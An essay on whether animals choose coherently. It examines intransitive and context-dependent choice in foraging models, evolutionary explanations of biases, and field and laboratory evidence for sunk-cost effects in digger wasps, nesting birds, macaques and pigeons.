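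The gull's circular choices also don't let anyone drain its energy. Omohundro's taxi rider gives up one city to get another, whereas a gull that takes a shrimp "instead of" worms gives up only 2 seconds on the worm bed. It would refuse to swap the whole bed for one shrimp.

### An option kept in reserve

*Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity* (Trimmer, 2013) models a predator that chooses which herd to attack, where the best strategy is the one that keeps it alive longest. Regularity, which is related to the independence principle but weaker, holds that adding an option to a menu can't make an animal choose one of the original options more often.

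A wolf with three kinds of prey shows why the best strategy might break this rule. Suppose the wolf must eat at least once in the next two days, and can rest tomorrow if it eats today. Hunting hares is safe but succeeds only half the time. Hunting deer kills the wolf 4% of the time, and if the wolf survives, it gets a meal 80% of the time. Hunting boar kills it 10% of the time and otherwise always provides a meal. If the wolf goes hungry today, it will hunt boar tomorrow because that gives it the best chance of surviving, 90% compared with 77% for deer (0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768).

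| | Hares today | Deer today |
|---|---|---|
| Boar nearby on both days | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% | 0.96 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 94% |
| No boar | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.768 = 88% | 0.96 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.768) = 92% |

The wolf should hunt hares if there are boar nearby and deer if there are not. It doesn't hunt boar today in either case, because that would give it only a 90% chance. But having boar to fall back on after a bad day lets it hunt hares, which is safe but often fails.

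Trimmer compares animals in the same state, so a difference in hunger can't explain the violation. The violation depends on the boar probably still being there tomorrow. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues call this property autocorrelation, meaning that conditions now resemble those in the near future. Without it, they write, the presence of one option would not affect the value of another. Waksberg and colleagues had argued that irregular choice could outcompete regular choice even without autocorrelation. Fawcett and colleagues reply that Waksberg's model left out every rule that responds to the animal's energy reserves, including the best rule. Showing that an odd habit beats a few alternatives is not enough to explain its evolution if a better one could have evolved.

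### Whether the inconsistency is real

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in the result on intransitive choice. He said the choices only seem inconsistent because there are really more than three options. For the gull, worms that will stay uncovered for hours are a different option from worms that are about to disappear. Gintis thought that apparent violations of independence usually arise because the modeller has left out the probability of such changes. A LessWrong discussion, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, makes the general point that someone who prefers A to B when she expects more B later may not prefer A to B in other circumstances.

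Gintis appears to be right. Fawcett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by noting that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, whereas an animal makes a long sequence of choices. In these models, the one-off choice is between whole strategies. Ranking the gull's possible strategies by how much food each brings in can't produce a cycle, because amounts of food are numbers. By this measure, the gull is a coherent agent with a state-based utility function, and so is a wolf that maximizes its chance of survival.

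This makes it harder to establish that an animal is incoherent. An experimenter who offers food in pairs sees only the three choices, and the animal may expect things the experimenter never intended. But an observer could also excuse every choice, since some utility function fits any history of behavior. The foraging models avoid this problem by fixing in advance what the animal maximizes. However, Howes and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, note that McNamara's model produces violations only when options may be unavailable later. An animal that has learned that its options never change, and still chooses in a circle, needs another explanation.

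The behavioral ecologist Tanya Latty, who has found inconsistent choices in slime moulds, suggested to Nature News that animals may choose this way because they rarely meet all their options side by side in the wild. They usually have to decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking, so a choice between two foods placed in front of them may be an unusual problem.

A strategy can also be best for a family line and look foolish for each member. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* considers individuals who each choose once in their lives between two actions that produce random numbers of offspring. Suppose mice that live for one year nest either in a valley or on a hill. In three years out of four the weather is dry, and valley nests raise 3 young each and hill nests none. In wet years the numbers are reversed. A mouse that maximised its average number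 of young would always nest in the valley and average 2.25, but a line of such mice would die out in the first wet year. If each mouse instead picks the valley with a probability of three quarters, the line multiplies by 2.25 in dry years and by 0.75 in wet ones. In the long run it grows about 1.7 times a year, which is the most that any probability can achieve.

An observer would see similar mice in identical conditions making different choices, with hill-nesters having fewer young on average than they would if they nested elsewhere. No mouse that maximized its own expected number of young would nest on a hill. But the line as a whole behaves coherently if we judge it by its long-run growth.

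### When a costly arrival makes an animal stay

None of these animals counts what it has spent. But the background rate can produce behavior that looks very like a sunk-cost effect.

Suppose a bumblebee gathers 10 units of nectar in its first minute at a clump of flowers, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If flights between clumps take 1 minute, it gathers nectar fastest by leaving after two minutes, which gives 16 units every 3 minutes, or 5.3 a minute, compared with 5.0 if it leaves after one minute and 4.8 if it leaves after three. If flights take 5 minutes, it gathers nectar fastest by staying for three minutes, which gives 19 units every 8 minutes, or 2.4 a minute, compared with 2.3 if it stays for two and 2.2 if it stays for four.

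A bee that spent more energy reaching a clump of flowers stays there longer because of the energy the next flight will take, rather than the energy it has already spent. Where clumps are far apart, flying to another one takes more energy.

A bee may know nothing about the distance to the next clump except that the last one was far. A simple rule would then be to stay three minutes after a long flight and two after a short one. In real meadows, where one long flight tends to follow another, this rule works as well as knowing the distances. Suppose an experimenter instead alternates flights of 1 and 5 minutes. Over the rest of the day, the bee's prospects are the same on average after either flight, but the next flight is always of the other kind. The best fixed plan is to leave every clump after two minutes, which earns 3.20 units a minute, while the rule earns 3.18. The bee now shows a real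 sunk-cost effect, because a past flight changes how long it stays without any benefit. The rule loses less than 1% here, and in a sparse meadow it earned 4% more than always leaving after two minutes.

### Rules in places where they did not evolve

*Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses two explanations for bad decisions by animals that selection has shaped. One is that biologists were wrong about what was best because they studied too simple a setting, as with the gull and the wolf. The other is that selection acts on rules, which only have to do well where they evolved. Rules that do about equally well there may perform very differently in a laboratory.

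They illustrate this with the dispute over the matching law, which says that animals often divide their responses among options in proportion to the rewards they have got from each. Suppose a pigeon can peck once a second at either of two keys. The first key loads a reward every 30 seconds and holds it until the pigeon pecks. The second gives a reward for one peck in ten. A pigeon that pecks the first key once every 30 seconds and the second key the rest of the time gets 1 + 2.9 = 3.9 rewards per 30 seconds. A pigeon that matches pecks the first key 10 times and the second 20 times, and gets 1 + 2 = 3 rewards. It makes a third of its pecks on the first key and gets a third of its rewards there, as the matching law requires, but it gets no more rewards than if it had pecked only the second key.

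If a timer set up the rewards on each key and each reward stayed until collected, matching would lose almost nothing, because any regular division of pecks would collect nearly every reward. Berries that ripen and pools that refill work more like timers than like slot machines. Matching might therefore spread in nature without animals ever facing a situation where it does badly.

Fawcett and colleagues build on this idea by modelling environments that change. In their simplest model, conditions have a fixed chance at each step of switching between two states, such as plenty and scarcity. If that chance is 10% a day, each state lasts ten days on average, and today's conditions will probably continue tomorrow. In a more elaborate model, the animal doesn't know whether its environment changes quickly or slowly, so it has to learn this from the changes it has seen. Two animals in identical conditions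 today can then have good reason to act differently, because they have experienced different conditions in the past.

This may explain successive contrast effects. For example, honeybees trained on a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only ever had 20%. The trained bees violate path independence, the principle that decisions should depend only on what the animal knows about the present state of the world, including itself. But if past conditions helped the bees' ancestors predict future ones, the memory of better nectar is part of that knowledge. Laboratory procedures remove any link between past and future conditions, but the bees still behave as if there were one. A similar explanation has been proposed for why animals, including starlings, come to prefer foods they first met when hungry.

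Like the squirrel with the trick nuts, such animals can be roughly rational in the biological sense and still fail the economic standard in a laboratory. This leaves a gap in the argument that selection produces coherent agents, because selection removes a habit only in environments where it is wasteful, and the pigeon's ancestors never faced key-pecking experiments.

The explanation is easy to overuse, since one can imagine a past environment to suit almost any mistake. Fawcett and colleagues therefore want models to predict where a bias will be strong. They expect many biases to be stronger in animals that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers. Studies have found contrast effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and several mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Fawcett and colleagues also suggest raising fruit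 flies or nematodes for many generations in environments with different patterns of change, to see whether different biases evolve.

Sometimes an animal's physiology offers a simpler explanation that doesn't require a changing environment. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that nematode worms preferred one odor to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. A specific combination of doses reliably produced this cycle, which the researchers traced to the way odors interact within single sensory neurons. Selection may have produced neurons that are imperfect but usually work, and the same species chose consistently among quantities of food in the study mentioned earlier.

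### Why animals want things other than descendants

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows why selection probably would not produce an agent that wants only descendants, even though that would be the simplest agent if selection favors whatever leaves the most descendants. In the model, an agent meets an opportunity and either accepts or rejects it. Each choice has its own probability of success (surviving to reproduce, say). The agent doesn't know these probabilities but gets a noisy signal of each, which it turns into an estimate using the same rule for every signal. It then maximizes expected utility. Selection shapes two numbers, the utility of success and the utility of the act itself.

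An agent that interpreted its signals perfectly would do best to care only about success. One that doesn't will generally do better if it also likes or dislikes the act itself. Suppose a deer has an 85% chance of surviving to breed if it grazes in a clearing and an 80% chance if it stays hungry in the wood, so it should graze. But it underestimates the danger of hunger and puts its chance in the wood at 88%, so it would stay there if it cared only about survival. Enjoying grazing by an amount equivalent to 8 percentage points of survival corrects for this mistake, because the deer then compares 85 + 8 = 93 with 88 and goes out to eat.

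The pleasure an act gives therefore needs to cover only the part of the act's value that the agent fails to grasp, so more useful acts need not be more pleasurable. Samuelson and Swinkels note that an agent who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need to enjoy courtship. The pleasure also matters only in close decisions, because a small liking for grazing makes no difference to a deer that would have grazed anyway.

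Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change the deer's tastes more easily than it can improve the deer's beliefs. A mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, and the animals whose tastes work out best will leave more young. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would be far harder, and an animal can't learn by trial and error that famine may follow many generations of plenty. Samuelson and Swinkels also show that even the best single rule for interpreting signals leaves the same problem.

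Sometimes no single value placed on a reward leads to good choices in every situation. Take a hunter who has good information about the dangers of hunting, because he can see how game and weather vary, but poor information about famine. If he badly wants steak, he will hunt when it is too dangerous, and if he wants it only a little, he will pass up a steak already in front of him. He would do better with a moderate liking for steak and a strong dislike of leaving one uneaten, because the dislike affects him only when a steak is there and so makes him eat without making him hunt. His preferences then depend on what else is on offer, and he might cross the road to avoid a steakhouse even on a day when he knew he would not go in.

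The model assumes that this hunter maximizes expected utility, but his utility function depends on acts and temptations as well as results, so he is coherent only in a broader sense than the gull. An agent that tends to give up too early because it can't judge how close it is to success could likewise benefit from an urge to finish what it has started. The urge would help only if the misjudgment were fairly constant. If tasks differed in how often they were worth finishing, it would make the agent persist with some hopeless ones.

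### When honoring past costs pays

The economists Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs*, propose two ways an urge to honor sunk costs might evolve. They begin with an observation by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A man who thinks going to the theater is good for him, but knows he won't feel like it on the night, can buy his ticket early so that he will go to avoid wasting the money. This works only if he already honors sunk costs, and Nozick gave no reason why he should.

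Eswaran and Neary's first model concerns temptation. Someone spends effort clearing land and planting a crop, and this effort is sunk. He must then work to get a harvest, but first a windfall of random size appears, which he can take without effort if he abandons the plot. Fitness is consumption minus effort. His problem is that he discounts the harvest because it lies in the future. They take this impatience as given and let evolution determine how unpleasant the remaining work feels.

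Suppose a man working a plot of land harvests 4 times the square root of his effort, and values the future at three quarters of its true worth. His best choice is to put in 4 units of effort and harvest 8, a gain of 4. But this feels like 3 to him, so he gives up the plot for a windfall of 3.5 and loses half a unit. Now suppose he also underestimates his effort by 10%. He puts in 4.9 units instead of 4, which reduces his true gain to 3.95. But the plot now feels worth 3.33, so he refuses windfalls between 3 and 3.33, which he would have been wrong to take. The loss from a slight distortion is at first negligible compared with the benefit of refusing more bad trades, so the best amount of distortion is always more than zero. Eswaran and Neary prove this for their general case.

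The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After any investment, the farmer in this model underestimates the burden of the remaining work, but not necessarily by more after a larger investment. Eswaran and Neary say they can't claim in general that the effect grows with investment, and in the example they plot, the work feels least burdensome after a moderate one. A larger investment also makes the remaining work more productive in their model, so farmers who have invested different amounts face different future returns. A tendency to finish evolves, and it may or may not come with a sunk-cost effect in the strict sense. This tendency only partly corrects for the farmer's impatience. He still plans to refuse windfalls that he later accepts, so he is not fully coherent over time, and he would do better without the impatience.

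It is unclear how far this applies to animals. Eswaran and Neary attribute the impatience to a conflict between older parts of the human brain and the prefrontal cortex, which can use symbols to weigh distant benefits. An animal that never makes long-term plans would not need to protect them from temptation.

Their second model concerns the defense of property, and they relate it to evidence on animal territories. One individual produces something, another may try to take it, and selection shapes how costly each feels the contest to be. In the stable outcome, producers undervalue the cost of defending what they have made and fight harder for it, while intruders overvalue the cost of trying to take it and hold back. This gives producers more reason to invest.

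Underestimating costs could benefit an animal defending its nest. Suppose the nest is worth 10 units to its owner, and driving off a determined intruder would cost 12. An owner that weighs the costs correctly gives up the nest. An owner that perceives the 12 units as 8 stays and fights, and ends up 2 units worse off than if it had left. But if more than one in six intruders turn back on meeting an owner that won't leave, the stubborn owner does better on average. This is possible because an intruder's behavior can depend on what owners are like. The soil, by contrast, was equally hard whatever kind of fox was digging, so the second fox, which dug on through the frozen layer, followed a dominated strategy.

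The same animal may be an owner one day and an intruder the next, so it might spend 12 units of effort on keeping a nest and then refuse to spend 9 on taking an equally good one. If we count only nests and effort, this is a contradiction of the kind the hospital argument is meant to rule out. The contradiction disappears when we include how rivals respond, because the same effort achieves more in defense than in attack. But the difference depends on the animal's role, and in the model as outlined, an owner that has put more into its nest need not fight harder for it.

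Explanations of this type warrant caution. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues argue in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that accounts of overconfidence based on its benefits in conflicts are still lacking in crucial respects. They distinguish biased perceptions, which can be optimal, from biased outcomes, which are not. An owner that perceived its costs correctly and fought anyway would deter intruders just as well, so the advantage of stubbornness does not by itself show that owners misjudge the cost.

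A third explanation relies on forgetting rather than on temptation or rivals. Eswaran and Neary describe a model by Baliga and Ely (2011) in which people who have forgotten a project's value use their past spending as information about it. Baliga and Ely call this habit a "memory kludge", a kludge being a clumsy fix that works.

Suppose a badger inspects sites for a burrow, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20 units, and starts digging only if a site is worth more than the total work it expects. One site takes 2 units of work to begin and should take 2 more to finish, so the badger starts only if it is worth more than 4. Another takes 8 to begin and should take 2 more to finish, so it must be worth more than 10. Over the winter the badger forgets what it thought of the two sites, and heavy rain leaves both needing 13 more units of work. The badger can now estimate each site's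 value only from the amount of earth it moved there. Sites where it would have done 2 units of work are worth 12 on average, and sites where it would have done 8 are worth 15. It should therefore abandon the first burrow and finish the second, although both need the same amount of further work.

Selection here favours animals that treat past effort as evidence of a prize's value. A badger with this habit is a coherent, forward-looking agent, because its choice depends on what it spent only when it doesn't know what the burrow is worth. The habit should therefore disappear in an animal that can see the value of the prize, whereas an urge that evolved to resist temptation should remain, and a willingness to overspend on defense should appear mainly when there is a rival. Past effort is also informative only if the animal chose how much to invest. When an experimenter randomly sets how long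 a rat must press a lever, the pressing is not evidence of the rat's earlier opinion of the food, and a rat that still relies on it is making a mistake.

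## Field observations of animals fighting, nesting and foraging

Biologists began arguing about sunk costs in animals while trying to explain why parents look after some of their young and desert others. In 1972 Robert Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and leaves the parent less able to invest in others. He emphasized that parents should avoid wasting what they had already invested, as Coleman and Gross recount in *Parental Investment Theory* (1991). By this reasoning, a bird that has sat on its eggs for two weeks should be more reluctant to desert them than a bird that laid yesterday.

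Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle objected in 1976 that the British government had defended its spending on Concorde in much the same way. They argued that a parent should base its decision on the payoff it can still expect. A bird that has sat on its eggs for two weeks may well do better to stay, but only because the eggs will hatch sooner and need less further work. Two birds whose eggs have the same prospects should behave alike, even if one has put less effort into them.

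### Two wasps in one burrow

A few years later Dawkins found an apparent counterexample. Dawkins and Brockmann (1980), in *Do Digger Wasps Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, analysed fights between females of *Sphex ichneumoneus*, a wasp that nests alone in the ground. A female paralyses katydids, which are relatives of crickets, with her sting and stores them in her burrow. She lays an egg, fills the burrow with soil and leaves the larva to eat the katydids. Occasionally two females stock the same burrow, and they usually fight over it until one flees. The winner keeps the burrow and all the katydids in it, whichever wasp caught them.

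A fight between two wasps over a burrow is close to a natural version of the same-future, different-past test. Suppose the burrow holds five katydids, two caught by one wasp and three by the other. The winner gets all five, so Dawkins and Brockmann at first expected both wasps to fight equally hard. But Dawkins reports in "Constraints on Perfection", a chapter of his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*, that each wasp seemed to fight for a time proportional to the number she had caught herself, rather than the number in the burrow.

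A fight's length is an imperfect measure of how much each wasp wanted the burrow. It shows how long the loser was prepared to stay, but only the minimum time the winner would have stayed. Researchers also did not randomly assign the number of katydids each wasp brought, so a wasp that had caught more may have fought longer because it was stronger.

Dawkins admits that the result disconcerted him, because he had worked to persuade his colleagues that the Concorde fallacy was a fallacy. He and Brockmann then asked whether the wasps might be doing the best they could under some constraint. They suggested that a wasp can't count the katydids in a burrow but can keep some measure of her own hunting. If she has brought three, she knows the burrow holds at least three, but not how many more her rival has added.

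Suppose rivals bring two katydids on average. A wasp that has brought three should expect the burrow to hold five, and a wasp that has brought one should expect three. If these two wasps meet, the burrow holds four, so the first has overestimated and the second has underestimated, though each made the best guess it could. Each wasp's own catch is evidence of the burrow's value, as the amount of earth was for the forgetful badger, although the badger had once known that value and the wasp never did.

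Whether a wasp should act on her estimate also depends on what other wasps do. Biologists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Both sides lose more the longer it goes on, and whoever stays longest wins the prize. If every wasp gave up after exactly two minutes, a wasp that stayed a few seconds longer would win every fight, so the two-minute habit would not last. A way of fighting is evolutionarily stable if, once most of the population uses it, no rare alternative does better. According to Dawkins, Alan Grafen showed that when each wasp knows only her own catch, the stable way of fighting is approximately one that the theorists Bishop and Cannings had already worked out for a general war of attrition. Wasps that fought this way would look very much like wasps that counted sunk costs.

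Selection may not have given *Sphex* the ability to count because counting would use more resources than the occasional bad fights it would prevent. A related wasp, *Ammophila campestris*, does assess its burrows. It feeds two or three larvae of different ages at once, each in its own burrow, and visits all of them early every morning. In work published in 1941, G. P. Baerends changed the contents of burrows and found that the female adjusted the whole day's deliveries to what she had found that morning. Changes he made at other times of day had no effect, even though she kept returning with food. Dawkins takes this as a sign that assessment uses up something, if only time. *Sphex* stocks one burrow at a time and would benefit from counting only when another wasp is using the same one, which is rare.

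Dawkins acknowledges that anyone who can add constraints after seeing the result can make almost any behavior look optimal, so the wasps can't count as evidence that animals optimize. He defends the method as a way to discover the constraints, assuming that selection optimizes within them. He also says that independent evidence from the same population supports the claim that the wasps can't assess a burrow's contents.

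Even firm proof of that claim would not show what motivates the wasps. An experimenter could copy Baerends and add katydids to a *Sphex* burrow while both owners were out hunting. If the fights stayed the same length, the wasps evidently didn't take account of the contents. But a wasp that knew the contents and cared only about her past effort would also fight for the same length of time. When an animal can't see the prize, using past effort as evidence of the prize's value can produce the same fights as a real sunk-cost effect.

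Other biologists have argued that the wasps would be right to fight this way even if they could count. *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (Fagerström, 1982) rejected the Concorde interpretation, and Coleman and Gross later developed a similar argument. Hunting uses up a wasp's limited time and energy. A wasp that caught three katydids has less left for future hunting than one that caught two, so the same five katydids are worth more to her compared with what she could still catch.

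The effect is real, but it looks too small to explain the fights. Suppose each wasp can catch sixty katydids in her life and has so far caught only those in this burrow, two by one wasp and three by the other. They have 58 and 57 left to catch, so the burrow is worth under 2% more to the wasp that caught three. If wasps fight in proportion to their own catch, she will fight 50% longer. The loss of future hunting could explain that whole difference only if a lifetime's catch were five katydids, as many as this one burrow holds. Dawkins's explanation doesn't have this problem, because each extra katydid a wasp catches herself raises her estimate of the burrow's value by a whole katydid.

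### Parents defending their young

Most early work on the question concerned nests, where past investment is harder to separate from future benefit than in the wasps' burrow. If each of a blackbird's four eggs has a 25% chance of producing a fledgling, and this chance rises to 75% shortly before the chicks leave the nest, then defending the nest protects one expected fledgling at the start and three at the end. If the parent attacks a crow more fiercely late in the season, an observer can't tell whether it is responding to the weeks it has spent sitting and feeding or to the chicks' better chances. Curio (1987) notes that costs and expected benefits both grow as any task nears completion, so researchers have to uncouple them to find out which one the animal is responding to.

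Researchers usually separated past investment from current clutch size by removing eggs. Coleman and Gross describe a typical design, in which some females begin with two eggs and others with four. Partway through, the experimenter takes two eggs from each larger clutch, then presents a dummy predator and scores how aggressively each female defends her nest. All the females now have two eggs, but those that began with four have worked harder. Several researchers who ran such tests found that past investment affected defense and concluded that animals commit the Concorde fallacy.

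Coleman and Gross reply that the two groups still don't have the same future. Suppose that a predator kills 12% of the mothers that attack it, and that attacking saves one chick on average. A mother that began with two eggs can expect to raise nine more young in later years. Attacking would lose her 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 of them on average, so she should hold back. A mother that began with four eggs has less energy left and can expect to raise only eight more. Attacking would lose her 0.96, so she should attack. Both mothers are forward-looking, and the one that has invested more defends more. *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy* (1985) had already pointed out that past investment and expected benefits are bound to be confounded if reproducing now reduces later reproduction, and proposed an experimental design for varying them independently.

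This effect is stronger the more closely a parent's past effort determines what it has left to give, and strongest if every animal has a fixed lifetime budget. Coleman and Gross accept that good or bad seasons for food weaken the link, as do environmental changes that affect how many young survive. Maestripieri and Alleva found that mother mice that had put twice the effort into their litters did not fight harder for them, which suggests that the effect can be too small to detect.

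Jokela and Vuorisalo (1992) complained in *How to Rescue the Concorde Fallacy* that almost any decision can be made to look sensible over a whole lifetime. They proposed a narrower definition, under which an animal commits the fallacy if it continues a well-defined activity after the activity's cost exceeds its benefit, whatever the animal may do later to make up for the mistake. Coleman and Gross answered that an animal's prospects are part of the costs and benefits at every moment, including when a fish decides whether to chase a predator away from its brood.

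Coleman and Gross are right that a parent responding to how its past has reduced its future prospects is not ignoring the future. But their argument doesn't establish their further conclusion that the Concorde fallacy has "no role" in understanding parental care, because a parent could still defend its young more than its reduced prospects justify. Their example of a male fish that risks his life to drive off a predator and survives suggests a test. Under their theory, once the risk is over, it should affect his later decisions only through the energy he used. If males that had survived great danger guarded their broods more fiercely than males that had used the same energy in safety, reduced prospects could not explain the difference.

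In their 1999 review, *The Sunk Cost and Concorde Effects*, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton concluded that there was no unambiguous case of an animal committing the sunk-cost fallacy. The wasps and the nesting birds support this conclusion, since each case has at least one forward-looking explanation. However, this does not show that animals ignore sunk costs, because an animal that counted them would have produced much of the same evidence.

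### Monkeys washing cucumber

The food-washing monkeys from the opening section, long-tailed macaques on Koram Island in Thailand, are a more recent candidate. *Food-washing monkeys recognize the law of diminishing returns* describes an experiment in which researchers put out trays of sliced cucumber 15 metres from the sea, with little sand on some slices and a lot on others, and filmed 42 monkeys handling food 1,282 times. A monkey could brush the sand off with its hands on the spot or carry the food to the water, which took 22 seconds on average.

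The claim that the monkeys washed for too long depends on a model in which cleaning for t seconds removes a share t / (c + t) of the sand, where c is the time it takes to remove half of it. The researchers estimated c from their own trials with cucumber and sand, at 0.27 seconds for washing and 0.99 for brushing. The rate to maximize is the share removed divided by the total time, h + t, where h is the time before cleaning starts, and it is highest when t = √(c × h). For washing, h is 23 seconds (22 seconds of carrying plus one second to look at the slice and reach for it), so the best washing time is √(0.27 × 23), or about 2.5 seconds. The researchers allowed for uncertainty in their measurements and gave 2.40 seconds, plus or minus 0.74.

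| | Brushing on the spot | Washing in the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Time before cleaning starts | 1 second | about 23 seconds |
| Best cleaning time in the model | 0.98 seconds | 2.40 seconds |
| Observed time, relative to the best | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Sand removed in the researchers' trials | 76% | 93% |

By this measure the monkeys washed for about 3.6 seconds per slice, longer than the model's best time. The researchers attribute some of the excess to the sunk cost of the walk, but the monkeys that brushed had carried nothing, and they exceeded the model's best time by more than the washers did. A strong dislike of sand, which the researchers also propose, would explain the excess in both cases.

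Longer washing after a longer walk would not be enough to show a sunk-cost effect either. The walk is part of h, so the best washing time in the model increases with the length of the walk, just as a bumblebee stays longer where clumps of flowers are far apart. Carrying times ranged from 5 to 78 seconds, and the best washing time rises from about 1.3 to 4.6 seconds over that range. To find a sunk-cost effect, the researchers would need to show that washing time rose more steeply than this.

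Maximizing the rate of sand removal is also a doubtful goal for the monkeys. By the model's formula, 2.4 seconds of washing removes 90% of the sand and 3.6 seconds removes 93%, so the extra 1.2 seconds removes nearly a third of the sand that would have gone into the monkey's mouth. About three quarters of the grains were quartz, which is harder than tooth enamel, so a monkey that needs its teeth for many years might gain from the extra washing. The model's best washing time is also the same however dirty the slice is, because the model counts only the proportion of sand removed. The monkeys hardly washed the cleanest slices and typically washed the sandiest for 3.3 seconds, which seems more sensible.

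The researchers acknowledge that their optimum leaves out effects on fitness, and that washing for longer may be wise if it preserves teeth. They doubt that hunger explains the monkeys' behavior, because a very hungry animal would be unlikely to put off eating food it already holds in order to wash it. Monkeys at the top and bottom of the hierarchy didn't wash at all. The researchers think the dominant ones accepted damage to their teeth in order to eat faster, which they need to do to keep their rank. If so, the best washing time differs from one monkey to another, and we can't use a single figure to judge which of them washed too much.

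### What the wild adds

Field studies can show how much an apparent mistake matters to the animal. A *Sphex* female that gives up a burrow loses food for her larva, whereas a laboratory animal that quits a lever may lose only a pellet. Field studies can also show how often an animal faces a given choice, which affects how strongly selection acts on the behavior and cannot be measured in a laboratory. Two *Sphex* females rarely share a burrow, so even a wasteful way of fighting might persist for a long time.

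Even wild animals may not face the conditions their ancestors faced, though. Gannets normally lay one egg, but they can raise two chicks when an experimenter adds a second egg. The ornithologist David Lack suggested that laying a single egg evolved when food was scarcer. On Koram Island, the macaques' food washing and the tourists who throw fruit onto their beach are both recent, so selection has had little time to act on how long the macaques wash a cucumber.

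The main difficulty is that wild animals choose how much to invest. A parent that has invested more usually has older young and less energy left, and a wasp that has caught more katydids has better evidence about the burrow. Observers can correct for the differences they know about, but only an experimenter who controls how much each animal invests can vary past investment and be sure that everything else is equal.

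## Laboratory tests of whether animals quit a losing task

Navarro and Fantino (2005) tested in the laboratory whether pigeons quit a losing task, and most later experiments on quitting adapt their procedure. A hungry pigeon has two keys to peck. The food key gives grain after a certain number of pecks, drawn at random for each trial: 10 on half the trials, 40 on a quarter, 80 on an eighth and 160 on an eighth. One peck on the escape key cancels the trial and starts another with a new number. The bird can't see which number it has, but if ten pecks have produced no grain, it must be in one of the longer trials.

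### When a pigeon should quit

A pigeon that finishes every trial makes an average of 10 × 1/2 + 40 × 1/4 + 80 × 1/8 + 160 × 1/8 = 45 pecks for each helping of grain. A pigeon that quits whenever ten pecks have failed gets grain on half its trials, so it averages 21 pecks per helping, with 10 in a trial that ends with grain, 10 in a trial that doesn't and 1 on the escape key. Quitting later also takes fewer pecks than never quitting, but the saving is smaller.

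| When the pigeon quits | Average pecks per helping |
|---|---|
| After 10 unrewarded pecks | 21 |
| After 40 | 34 |
| After 80 | 40 |
| Never | 45 |

Researchers usually compare persisting with starting a new trial that the bird will finish however long it takes. After ten unrewarded pecks, the grain is another 70 pecks away on average, while a new trial takes an average of 45, so Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012), in *Providing a reinforcement history that reduces the sunk cost effect*, calculate that persisting takes about 25 extra pecks. This is an underestimate, because a bird that quits bad trials needs one peck to escape and then an average of 21 to get its grain, so persisting wastes 48 pecks on average.

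In this task, unrewarded pecks can mean that the grain is far off. After 40 of them, it is 80 more pecks away on average. But a bird that has missed the best moment to quit should sometimes carry on. After 35 pecks, for example, five more give it an even chance of grain. Going on to 40 and then quitting if necessary therefore takes 5 + 1/2 × 22 = 16 pecks on average, compared with 22 if it quits at once. By the same calculation, any bird that has made 30 pecks should go on to 40. Its earlier pecks matter only because they have brought the fortieth closer.

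An animal that finishes every trial, like the squirrel that always finishes its nuts, is inefficient but isn't necessarily showing a sunk-cost effect. Researchers in this field still tend to call it a sunk-cost error whenever an animal finishes a trial it should have quit. Their results show how often animals waste effort, but an animal might do so because it hasn't noticed the trial has gone bad, has learned to persist, is reluctant to switch, or is swayed by the effort it has already spent.

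### Whether the animal notices

In one version of Navarro and Fantino's task, the food key changed color after the 10th, 40th and 80th pecks, and all four pigeons quit after ten. In the other, the key stayed the same color, and three of the four persisted. The color change affected neither how many pecks the birds had made nor how much work remained. If ten pecks had been enough to commit a bird to a trial, the birds should have persisted in both versions. More likely, the birds that persisted failed to notice, without the color change, that the trial was no longer worth finishing.

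In *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016) argue that the unsignalled task is a poor match for the human fallacy because it doesn't signal to the animal that continuing is a mistake. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde after it was clear the project would lose money. If they hadn't known that, few people would call their decision irrational. Fujimaki and Sakagami therefore want a test of irrationality to include such a signal, and pigeons given one quit.

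Even without a signal, a pigeon could in principle keep track of its own pecks. Macaskill and Hackenberg made this harder by doubling all four peck requirements and then doubling them again, which moved the best moment to quit to 20 pecks and then to 40. Finishing every trial now took 90 and then 180 pecks per helping, compared with 41 and 81 for quitting at the best moment. Five of the six birds had finished nearly all the long trials in the original version, and four of those five still finished at least 82% of them in the new versions. The sixth bird quit early in the original and doubled versions but finished 97% of the long trials in the third version, where persisting wasted the most effort.

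The sixth bird may have become more attached to the trial because forty pecks are a larger investment than ten. It may also have had trouble recognizing when to quit, since forty pecks are harder to tell apart from thirty or fifty than ten are from none. Another bird's errors fit the second explanation better. When the best moment to quit was after 40 pecks, its quits clustered before 20 pecks and around 60. Attachment to past work can't explain quitting before the first chance of grain. Macaskill and Hackenberg suggest adding a color change at the fortieth peck, which would make the moment easier to recognize without changing the investment. They report that unpublished data from their laboratory favor the recognition explanation.

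A version that uses time instead of pecks also supports this explanation. In *A good time to leave*, pecking one key produced food after a short interval on half the trials. On the other half, a longer interval ended without food. The two kinds of trial looked the same, and pigeons often kept pecking through the long interval instead of switching to a key that could take them back to a short one. Whether they switched depended on how well they could distinguish the two intervals.

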